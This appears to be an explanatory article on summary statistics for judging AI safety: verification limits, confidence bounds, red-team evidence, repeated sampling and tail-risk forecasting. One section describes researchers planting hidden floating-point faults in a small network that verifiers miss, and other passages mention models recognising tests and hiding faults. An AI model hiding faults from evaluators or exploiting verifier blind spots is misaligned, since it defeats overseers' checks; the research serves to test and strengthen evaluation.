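# Summary Measures for Judging AI Systems That Cannot Be Fully Verified

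## What summary measures are and why decisions rest on them

A summary measure of an AI system is one or a few numbers that someone computes from the system's behaviour or internal workings and uses in place of full knowledge of it. The target quantity is what that person wants to learn. If a tester sends a model 520 prompts and sees no harmful answer, the summary measure is "0 in 520". The target quantity is usually the rate at which the model will give harmful answers to the public, which can differ greatly from the rate in the test.

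Decisions about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, rest largely on summary measures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that every major laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that capabilities, deployment and revenues are rising faster than anyone's ability to measure and manage the risks. It lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, among the practical obstacles to testing.

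### The running case

A developer has trained a model that it expects to answer one billion requests, and must decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The developer does not know the model's harm rate, p, which is the probability that one trial produces a harmful output under a stated scoring rule. A trial is one independent unit of testing, here a single request and its answer.

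Suppose the probability p that a model gives a harmful answer to a request is one in a million. Over a billion requests, the expected number of harmful answers is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000, and if requests fail independently, the actual number will almost certainly lie between 900 and 1,100. Yet a tester who tried 1,000 requests would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing any failures. At p = 10⁻³ the expected number of harmful answers is a million, and at p = 10⁻⁹ it is one. Whether 1,000 is tolerable depends on whether the harmful answers are, for example, rude replies or working instructions for a weapon.

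### Why full verification is out of reach

The developer would like a proof that no request produces a harmful answer, but there are far too many possible requests to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads) can receive 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, different prompts of 100 tokens. A billion tests would cover about one in 10⁴⁶¹ of them.

Verification programs avoid this enumeration by reasoning about the network's arithmetic. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) gives a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The next computes z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂), and the outputs are y₁ = z₃ and y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄. The weights are the multipliers that training fixes, such as the 3 in the formula for z₃. The activations are the intermediate values that a particular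 input produces. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, for example, then z₁ = 3, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 6 and z₄ = 0. A verifier takes a network and a property and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set. It is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict instead of answering "unknown".

For the transformer, the architecture of today's language models, a verifier with both properties is impossible or needs a very large amount of computation. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies one of the simplest questions about a transformer encoder, a version that reads a text and returns a verdict: does any input lead to one particular output? For idealised encoders with no fixed limit on numerical precision, no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Real computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits,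 which makes the question answerable in principle, but it is still NEXPTIME-hard, so no method can be fast on all networks. If the length of the input is also capped, the problem is NP-complete in the more favourable of two formulations, and nobody knows a fast general method for NP-complete problems. These are worst-case results, so particular networks can be easier, and the theorems do not cover methods that may answer "unknown".

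Verification has made some progress on narrow questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers and still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem. The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and the constants added to them). The vision transformer benchmark used networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which their designers had deliberately kept shallow and narrow. The verifiers had to check whether changing each pixel of one image by at most 1/255 would leave its label unchanged. One family of methods, Lipschitz-based certification, has been applied to image models with a billion parameters, but for the same kind of local property. Proofs about the average accuracy of transformers exist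 only for very small ones.

A developer deciding on a release also needs to know how common bad prompts are, since at least one almost surely exists among 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) estimated how many inputs violate a property, rather than checking whether any do. Exact counting is #P-hard, at least as hard as checking whether a violation exists, so they computed estimates within a chosen factor of the true count at a chosen confidence. Their tool handled 97.1% of 1,056 such problems within 24 hours each, on simplified networks of 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. However, even an exact count would not measure how often the public enters bad prompts, because it weights all inputs equally and people type some strings more often than others.

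Harmfulness is also hard to verify, because a verifier needs a property in mathematical form, such as "the label does not change", and "this answer would help a poisoner" has no such form. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a US National Science Foundation workshop whose participants found no single concise definition of safety and agreed that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory, for example, does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The participants also noted that formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties, which concern meaning, because they rarely have a formula. Developers instead use a scoring rule, which a human rater or another model applies to each answer. The rule then becomes part of the target quantity. As Kaur points out, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers produces a higher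 harm rate from the same model.

### The network on paper and the network in use

Even a successful proof may not apply to the deployed network. Most verifiers analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain every output the deployed network might produce. It proves that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

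The argument depends on the order of addition. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. The order in which a deployed network adds its terms depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and it can vary from run to run. Verifiers account for rounding by carrying a lower and an upper bound through each addition, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the exact sum. It also contains the deployed output if the verifier adds in the same fixed order as the deployed network. But if the deployed network may add in any order, its output falls outside the interval for some input and some order used by the verifier. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest before adding them does not prevent this.

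Szász and colleagues tested this on real verifiers by planting hidden faults in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A single added neuron computes a sum like the one above and switches the fault on when the result shows a particular precision or order of addition. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the fault off and 0.11% with it on. In one of these networks, the fault switched off when the batch on a GPU grew from one image to ten. All ten verifier configurations they ran caught the easiest of the three order-based faults, and four caught a harder one. None caught the hardest, or the fault triggered by a change of numerical precision. The hardest order-based fault never switched on in any environment they tried, so missing it was a failure in principle, but the precision fault did switch on.

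An attacker caused these faults by choosing the weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines whether ordinary training produces similar faults, for certifiers that use a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the network's outputs can change as its input changes. If the winning class leads its rival by 2 and the constant for that lead is 5, a change of size 0.3 can cut the lead by at most 1.5, so the winning class stays the same. In three naturally trained image models, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the standard sizes of 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard sizes, a search from the test images found none. With tampered weights, the search found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 certified digit images, and for 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images in two other models.

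So the danger looks small for a developer that trained its own model, and larger for anyone who receives weights from a party they do not trust. Murray partly fixed the problem by building a certifier that allows for rounding. With it, the share of test images both certified and correctly classified fell from 35.95% to 16.96% on the hardest image set, or to 27.52% with extra measurements before deployment. The method covers small dense networks under standard rounding rules. Murray leaves the specialised hardware routines that large models depend on to future work.

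### Harm rate, confidence bound, prior odds and likelihood ratio

A developer without a proof tests the model instead. Suppose it runs 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and gets no harmful output. A model with harm rate p passes such a test with probability (1 − p)⁵²⁰. A 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, here 0.57%, and any higher rate would make passing even less likely. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish this figure instead of merely stating that they observed no harm. The figure matters in the running case because 0.57% of a billion requests is 5.7 million harmful answers.

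The bound does not give the probability that the model is unsafe. To estimate that, the developer needs a starting belief and a way to update it. Let "unsafe" mean p = 0.001 and "acceptable" mean p = 0.0005. The prior odds, O₀, are the odds that the model is unsafe, judged before seeing the result. A developer who puts the chance at 20% has prior odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio, Λ, is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. An unsafe model passes all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time and an acceptable one 77.1% of the time, so Λ = 0.77. Multiplying the prior odds by Λ gives new odds of 0.19, or a 16% chance that the model is unsafe. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so 0.77 is weak evidence. How far the odds must fall before release makes sense depends on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model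 or withhold an acceptable one.

### What an average discards

Two models can both have a harm rate of 0.1% but fail in different ways. Model A fails at random, with a 0.1% chance on any request. Model B fails on every request about one topic, such as the safe dose of a certain drug, and never on anything else; that topic makes up 0.1% of requests. Over a billion requests, each model gives about a million harmful answers, and the number of harmful answers in a random sample of individual requests follows the same distribution for both.

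The two models still call for different decisions. Someone who asks ten questions about the drug gets ten harmful answers from model B, but has only a 1% chance of getting one from model A. An attacker needs about a thousand attempts to get a harmful answer from A, but only one from B once the topic is known. Filtering out the topic would prevent B's failures but not A's, which aren't tied to any topic. If a news story raises the topic's share of requests to 5%, B's harm rate rises fiftyfold and A's doesn't change. Sorting the failures by topic, or sending each prompt several times, would reveal this difference, which doesn't show up in the average.

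Model B also shows that a test of any size can mislead. If the test set omits the drug, B passes whether the set has ten prompts or a million. More generally, Kaur argues that a clean result limits the harm rate on the kind of prompts tested, but places no limit on the rate in use unless a linking assumption connects test conditions to deployment conditions.

### Four kinds of support

Summary measures rest on different kinds of evidence. A worst-case proof, such as a Lipschitz certificate, covers every input in a stated set and doesn't rely on probability. Its weaknesses are that the set is narrow and that the mathematical description may not match the machine that runs the network.

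A statistical bound can be wrong, but the chance of that is limited if the sampling was done as stated. The 0.57% above holds if the 520 prompts are independent draws from the requests the developer cares about. If someone wrote them by hand as variations on a few templates, the calculation still gives 0.57%, but that figure is no longer guaranteed. The counts of Baluta and colleagues also have statistical support, but the chance of error comes from the algorithm's own random choices, so the user doesn't need to trust a sample of prompts.

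There are reasons to expect a heuristic estimate to be roughly right, but there is no proven limit on its error. SobolBox, one of the entrants that Kaulen and colleagues describe, spreads sample points evenly over the allowed inputs, starts further searches from the points with the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. In the tool's description, these verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound". A heuristic estimate can be closer to the truth than a proved bound, which is often very loose, but nobody can tell from the number alone how far off the estimate is.

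Some measures are supported only by a correlation between the score and the target quantity in the cases people have examined. One example is a classifier that scores a model's activations for deception. Medicine has long used such proxies, and Kaur cites its rule that a proxy supports claims about the outcome that matters only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. For an AI system, that population includes the next model and the next kind of request, for which nobody has yet checked the correlation.

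## Failure rates measured by ordinary testing

The most direct way to estimate a harm rate is to run the model on n trials and count the harmful outputs. This estimate assumes that every trial has the same probability p of producing harm and that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the others. Each trial then produces no harm with probability 1 − p, and all n produce no harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

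### What a clean result rules out

Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 520 prompts, this is the 0.57% given earlier. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is roughly 3/n, or 0.58% for 520 prompts. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The exact method for any number of failures is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If k of n outputs are harmful, its 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer harmful outputs is 5%. For 520 outputs, the bound is 0.57% if none are harmful and 0.91% if one is. The 95% means that a tester who uses the method on many models will state a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

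The interval also has a lower bound, which is less useful when testing finds no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the interval to a language model's probability of harmful output. The lower bound is zero when no samples are harmful, and both bounds jump abruptly as samples accumulate.

In the running case, a developer needs about three million clean trials to be 95% confident that p is at most one in a million. For a bound of one in a billion, it would need three billion, which is three times the number of requests it expects the model to answer.

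### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same formula, in which a program that fails on each input with probability p fails at least once in n inputs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. They consider a system whose permitted chance of failure is 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

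Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 16 days. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies at once without waiting for users. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to decide whether each output is correct, which often makes a test much slower than normal operation.

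Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. For an observer with no prior view, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t = t₀, so an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. If the same formula is applied to requests instead of hours, a developer who has seen 520 prompts without a failure should put the chance that the next billion requests all pass at about one in two million.

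An observer who already believes a system is reliable can reach that conclusion with less testing, but mostly because of the prior belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

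### How far a clean result shifts belief

Many harms are far more common than one in a billion, and for these a test of ordinary size can be informative. Kaur, in a single-author preprint of July 2026, works out where the change occurs. The calculation compares an unsafe model with harm rate p_u and an acceptable one with harm rate p_s = r × p_u. In most of the examples r is 0.5, because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction in harm. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

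Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

For small rates, ln Λ₀ is about −n × p_u × (1 − r). Testing more prompts pushes Λ₀ towards zero, which is strong evidence of acceptability. Making the harm rarer pushes it back towards 1, which is no evidence. If the developer requires Λ₀ to be no larger than an evidence threshold τ, the number of trials must be at least about

n = −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)].

Suppose the developer can run at most N_max independent trials. Substituting N_max for n and solving for the rate gives a boundary, p_min = −ln τ / [N_max(1 − r)]. Kaur proves that above this rate some test within this limit can meet the threshold with a clean result, and that below it none can, no matter how varied the prompts are. With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one harmful answer in 72,000. Switching to a stricter judge can move a category of harm above the boundary.

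The boundary also depends on r, which the developer chooses. Setting r = 0 compares the unsafe model with one that never produces harm. Lowering r from 0.5 to 0 raises the factor 1 − r from 0.5 to 1, which halves the number of trials. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of two or ten. The columns for r = 0.5 are from Kaur, and those for r = 0 apply the same formula.

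| Harm rate if unsafe | Factor of 2, r = 0.5 | Factor of 2, r = 0 | Factor of 10, r = 0.5 | Factor of 10, r = 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 69 | 458 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 693 | 4,602 | 2,302 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 6,932 | 46,049 | 23,025 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 69,315 | 460,514 | 230,258 |

The main result still holds after this change, since halving the sample matters little when the required number of trials rises tenfold from each row to the next. A change in the other direction has a larger effect. At r = 0.9, where the acceptable model is only 10% better than the unsafe one, every figure is about five times its value in the r = 0.5 columns.

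### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Suppose the test finds exactly one harmful output. The probability of this is n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹.

With 520 prompts, p_u = 0.001 and r = 0.5, Λ₁ is 1.54, compared with 0.77 for a clean result. To compare results that support opposite conclusions, Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The single failure gives 0.625 bits of evidence for "unsafe" and the clean result gives 0.375 bits for "acceptable", so the failure is 1.7 times as strong as evidence.

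The clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure only when p_u is above about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. At p_u = 1%, the clean result provides 1.4 times as many bits as one failure.

This comparison at 1% is easy to misread because both results favour "acceptable", zero failures more strongly than one. An unsafe model with that rate would average 5.2 harmful outputs in 520 prompts and an acceptable one 2.6, so even a single failure is more likely to come from an acceptable model. A single failure favours "unsafe" only when p_u is below about 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate. So a clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only when p_u is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

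The crossing rate is also much more sensitive to r than the sample size is. For 520 prompts, it rises to 0.25% at r = 0.1 and 0.45% at r = 0.01. As r approaches 0, the factor 1/r grows without limit, and a single genuine failure becomes decisive because a model that never produces harm could not have produced it. A clean result can therefore outweigh a failure only if the developer is willing to call a model that sometimes fails acceptable.

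For some harms, the developer wants to know whether the model can produce the harmful output at all. A reproduced failure is then strong evidence that it can, whatever the failure rate. If the procedure gives false alarms 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. A clean result barely changes the odds, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would probably pass too.

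### The size of existing test suites

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used evaluation suites. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. At 0.1%, meeting the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, more than the largest suite has. A model with that rate would get a clean result on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73.1% of the time.

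Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. Kaur simulated each suite's power, its chance of detecting a real fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power was 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

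The audit is a calculation based on the number of prompts in each suite and assumed harm rates, so it does not measure prompt quality. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests used to check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. As Kaur acknowledges, putting them on one scale is a simplification, justified only because developers cite them all to support similar claims.

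### Red-team campaigns and positive controls

A red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, usually adapts each prompt to the model's last answer. The prompts then depend on one another, so an expert who sends a hundred of them in one campaign has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different person or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their evidence by counting the prompts separately.

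Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing has likelihood ratio (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), and per-trial discrimination is the absolute value of this ratio's base-2 logarithm, in bits. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11, which gives 3.17 bits. With a fixed set of prompts for which p_u = 0.001 and r = 0.5, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no failures to match this.

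If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio for a failed campaign becomes 0.1/0.15 = 0.67, or 0.58 bits. Five failed campaigns together then give 2.92 bits, less than one failure of the sharper campaign. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both unsafe and acceptable models, its failure provides no evidence at all. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, is 90% against the unsafe model in all three cases, so it can't show how much evidence a failed attack provides. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur does not estimate them for any real procedure.

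To estimate q₁, a tester needs to try the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Without one, a red-team campaign that finds nothing might mean either that the model is acceptable or that the team could not have found the fault. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

The control needs enough trials to estimate q₁ precisely. If nine of ten campaigns succeed against it, the estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the 95% lower bound is only 0.61. With q₀ = 0.1, a clean campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence at the estimate and 1.19 bits at the lower bound. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models that the tester already has good reason to think are acceptable. A cautious tester can use an upper bound on q₀, which understates the evidence. Even a well-measured q₁ will be too high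 if the new model recognises the test and hides a fault that the control did not hide.

### Trials that are not independent

Test sets often contain many prompts written from one template. A model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others, so these prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for families of 10 and 3.4 for families of 25. In the second case, 520 prompts would have an effective sample size of about 153.

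The effective sample size is an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting it into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model is more accurate. It gives each family its own harm rate, drawn from a distribution whose spread depends on ρ. If AdvBench consisted of 52 families of 10 prompts with ρ = 0.1, this model would raise the 95% upper bound after a clean result from 0.57% to about 0.82%. If every prompt in a family always had the same outcome, there would be only 52 independent trials, and the bound would be 5.6%.

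The meaning of a failure rate depends on what counts as one trial, which is unclear in the model card for Claude 2, a model Anthropic released in 2023. The card reports that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt is a trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and users receive individual responses, so the rate per prompt may not be the rate users encounter.

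Kaur points out that nobody can calculate the rate per response, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses. According to the card, one flagged prompt produced the bad behaviour in about half of its samples, so responses to the same prompt varied but were not independent draws from the whole set. In nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with enough information to correct for clustering.

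### Sampling the same prompt many times

A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three tries in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, applied this idea to four models, using 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model first answered every prompt three times, as in a conventional benchmark, and then 100 times. For this comparison, Broadwater set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

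In the three-sample test, the small open models Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 samples per prompt, 19.5% of Gemma's answers and 7.8% of GPT-OSS's counted as failures. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests fail to reveal differences in reliability, but the number of samples can't explain the whole gap, because averages over three and 100 samples estimate the same rate. The larger sample only makes the estimate less noisy.

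Part of the gap comes from the scoring. An answer that neither clearly refused a harmful request nor gave harmful instructions earned half a point in the first test but counted as a full failure in the second. Applying the first test's scoring to the second test's answers still gives only about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the reported scores. The two tests must therefore differ in something besides sampling depth and the half points.

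The definition of failure also changes how the models compare. If only harmful answers count, Gemma failed 4.2 times as often as GPT-OSS (5.4% against 1.3%). Adding answers that didn't clearly refuse raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish, which only GPT-OSS produced often, lowers it to 2.5. Another language model assigned these labels, and Broadwater checked a random 100 of them by hand.

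Repeated sampling shows which prompts a model fails every time and which it fails occasionally, but it provides much less information about requests outside the 90 tested. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.5, the design effect would be 50.5, and the 9,000 answers from each model would be equivalent to about 178 independent answers.

Broadwater estimates that sampling each of 225 prompts 50 times would cost about $0.95 for one model, including the judging. At that price, the 100,000 trials in the boundary example above would cost about $8. Larger models cost more to test, but for small ones, money is less of a constraint than the supply of independent prompts and accurate judging. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 would report about 100 failures in 100,000 answers from a harmless model.

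Instead of measuring a failure rate, a tester can estimate how many responses a model is likely to give before an unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute a lower bound on this number without assuming a particular probability distribution. The method reduces the sampling needed by choosing how to divide the sampling budget.

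### Bounds for whole conversations

Harm may also emerge over several turns of a conversation, when each question looks innocent but the answers build towards something dangerous. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) therefore count each whole conversation as one trial. A fixed benchmark of 20 attacks, each with five questions, covers only 20 conversations, but the same 100 questions can form up to 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences of five. To test this larger set, they define a probability distribution over sequences and run the model on independent samples from it. A judge model marks whether any answer in a conversation reveals a harmful target, such as how to build a bomb, and the number of failures gives a confidence interval for the failure rate under that distribution.

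The distributions represent different attackers. One picks questions at random. Another follows a path through a graph that links questions with similar meanings, and may have to end on a dangerous question. A third adapts, tending to move closer to the harmful target after an answer and further away after a refusal.

For the worst model, the lower bound on the probability of a catastrophic answer was as high as 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest models tested, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 were the riskiest. A high lower bound is strong evidence against a model because it shows that one way of choosing questions that can be described often produces catastrophic answers. A low upper bound would be weaker evidence that a model is safe, because it applies only to the chosen distribution of questions, and attackers may choose theirs differently.

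Bounding the safety of each turn separately and multiplying the bounds gives a loose bound for long conversations. If every turn is safe with probability at least 99%, the bound for 20 turns is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To tighten the bound, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups similar conversation states into modes and bounds safety within each mode and at the transitions between them. In experiments on six models, observed safety was higher than the certified bounds.

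### Measuring "five-nines" reliability

Engineers call a system that succeeds 99.999% of the time "five-nines" reliable. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) start from the number of samples needed to measure such a low failure rate by ordinary sampling. With n samples, the standard error of a measured failure rate p is about √(p/n), so estimating p = 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ takes ten million samples.

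They looked for a way to measure failure rates with fewer model runs, using school arithmetic problems whose answers a program can check. They made about 100,000 problems from each of nine templates by changing the names and numbers. The failures clustered heavily. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their method draws more problems from the regions where failures have already appeared, then weights the results to estimate the overall rate. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision.

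With a majority vote over 16 answers, GPT-OSS-20B failed on 0.0254% of the problems from one template and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate, and a small benchmark could not distinguish them. But most of the failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured were between 0.01% and 0.1%, ten to a hundred times higher than five-nines (99.999%) reliability allows. They left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to detect within their budget. The method also requires some failures, because a round of sampling that finds none leaves the sampling distribution unchanged.

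## Estimates of failures too rare to appear in tests

A binomial bound counts every trial without a failure equally, so a refusal counts the same whether the model had a 10% chance of complying or a one-in-a-billion chance. When failures are too rare to appear in a test, a tester can measure how close the model came to failing and extrapolate to a failure rate. Alternatively, the tester can sample in a way that makes failures more likely, then correct the estimate for that bias.

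### Three target quantities

Language models choose their words partly at random, so each prompt x has its own probability p(x) of producing a harmful answer. The average of p(x) over all requests is the harm rate p. Testers estimate three other quantities from p(x):

- the value of p(x) for one prompt, which is how often harm appears if someone sends that prompt many times;
- the share of prompts for which p(x) is above a cutoff, such as 0.5;
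- the largest p(x) among n prompts, which stands for the most dangerous request in a deployment of that size.

Models A and B from the introduction both have a harm rate of 0.1%, but they differ on all three measures. Model A fails at random, so p(x) is 0.001 for every prompt, no prompt is above 0.5, and the highest p(x) among 10,000 prompts is also 0.001. Model B fails on one drug, so p(x) is 1 for prompts about that drug and 0 for all others, 0.1% of prompts are above 0.5, and the highest p(x) among 10,000 prompts is almost certainly 1.

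A harmful answer can be likely across many prompts even when p(x) is small for each one. If 100,000 prompts each have p(x) = 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that many requests have a small but non-zero probability, p(x), of getting a harmful answer. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the answers counted as harmful may be errors by the judge model, since a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000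 answers would by itself flag 63% of the requests.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They compute p(x) for each of m test prompts and turn it into a risk score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)).

The score rises with p(x): it is −2.22 for a probability of 10⁻⁴, −1.93 for 10⁻³ and 0.37 for one half. They keep only the ten highest scores. For each of these they estimate the survival S, the share of all prompts that would score higher. The usual estimate for the i-th highest of m scores is i/(m + 1). They then fit a straight line through the ten points by least squares,

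ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. One prompt in n scores above the level at which S = 1/n, so the forecast for the worst of n prompts is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) turns it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel, ln S is nearly linear in the score. Using the line assumes that a model's scores have this shape and that the test includes scores high enough for it to appear.

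Suppose a tester scores 999 prompts. The highest p(x) is 10⁻³, with S = 1/1,000, and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁴, with S = 10/1,000. For simplicity, assume the line passes exactly through these two points. If we write p(x) as 10⁻ᵉ, e falls from 4 to 3 as prompts become ten times rarer. On such a line, each further factor of ten in rarity multiplies e by 3/4 again.

| Prompts in deployment | Exponent e | Forecast for the worst prompt |
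|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.53 | 29% |

No prompt in the test had more than a 0.1% chance of producing harm, but the forecast for a billion requests includes one that produces harm 29% of the time. The forecast is also sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. If the highest chance of harm had been 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the last row would be 9%.

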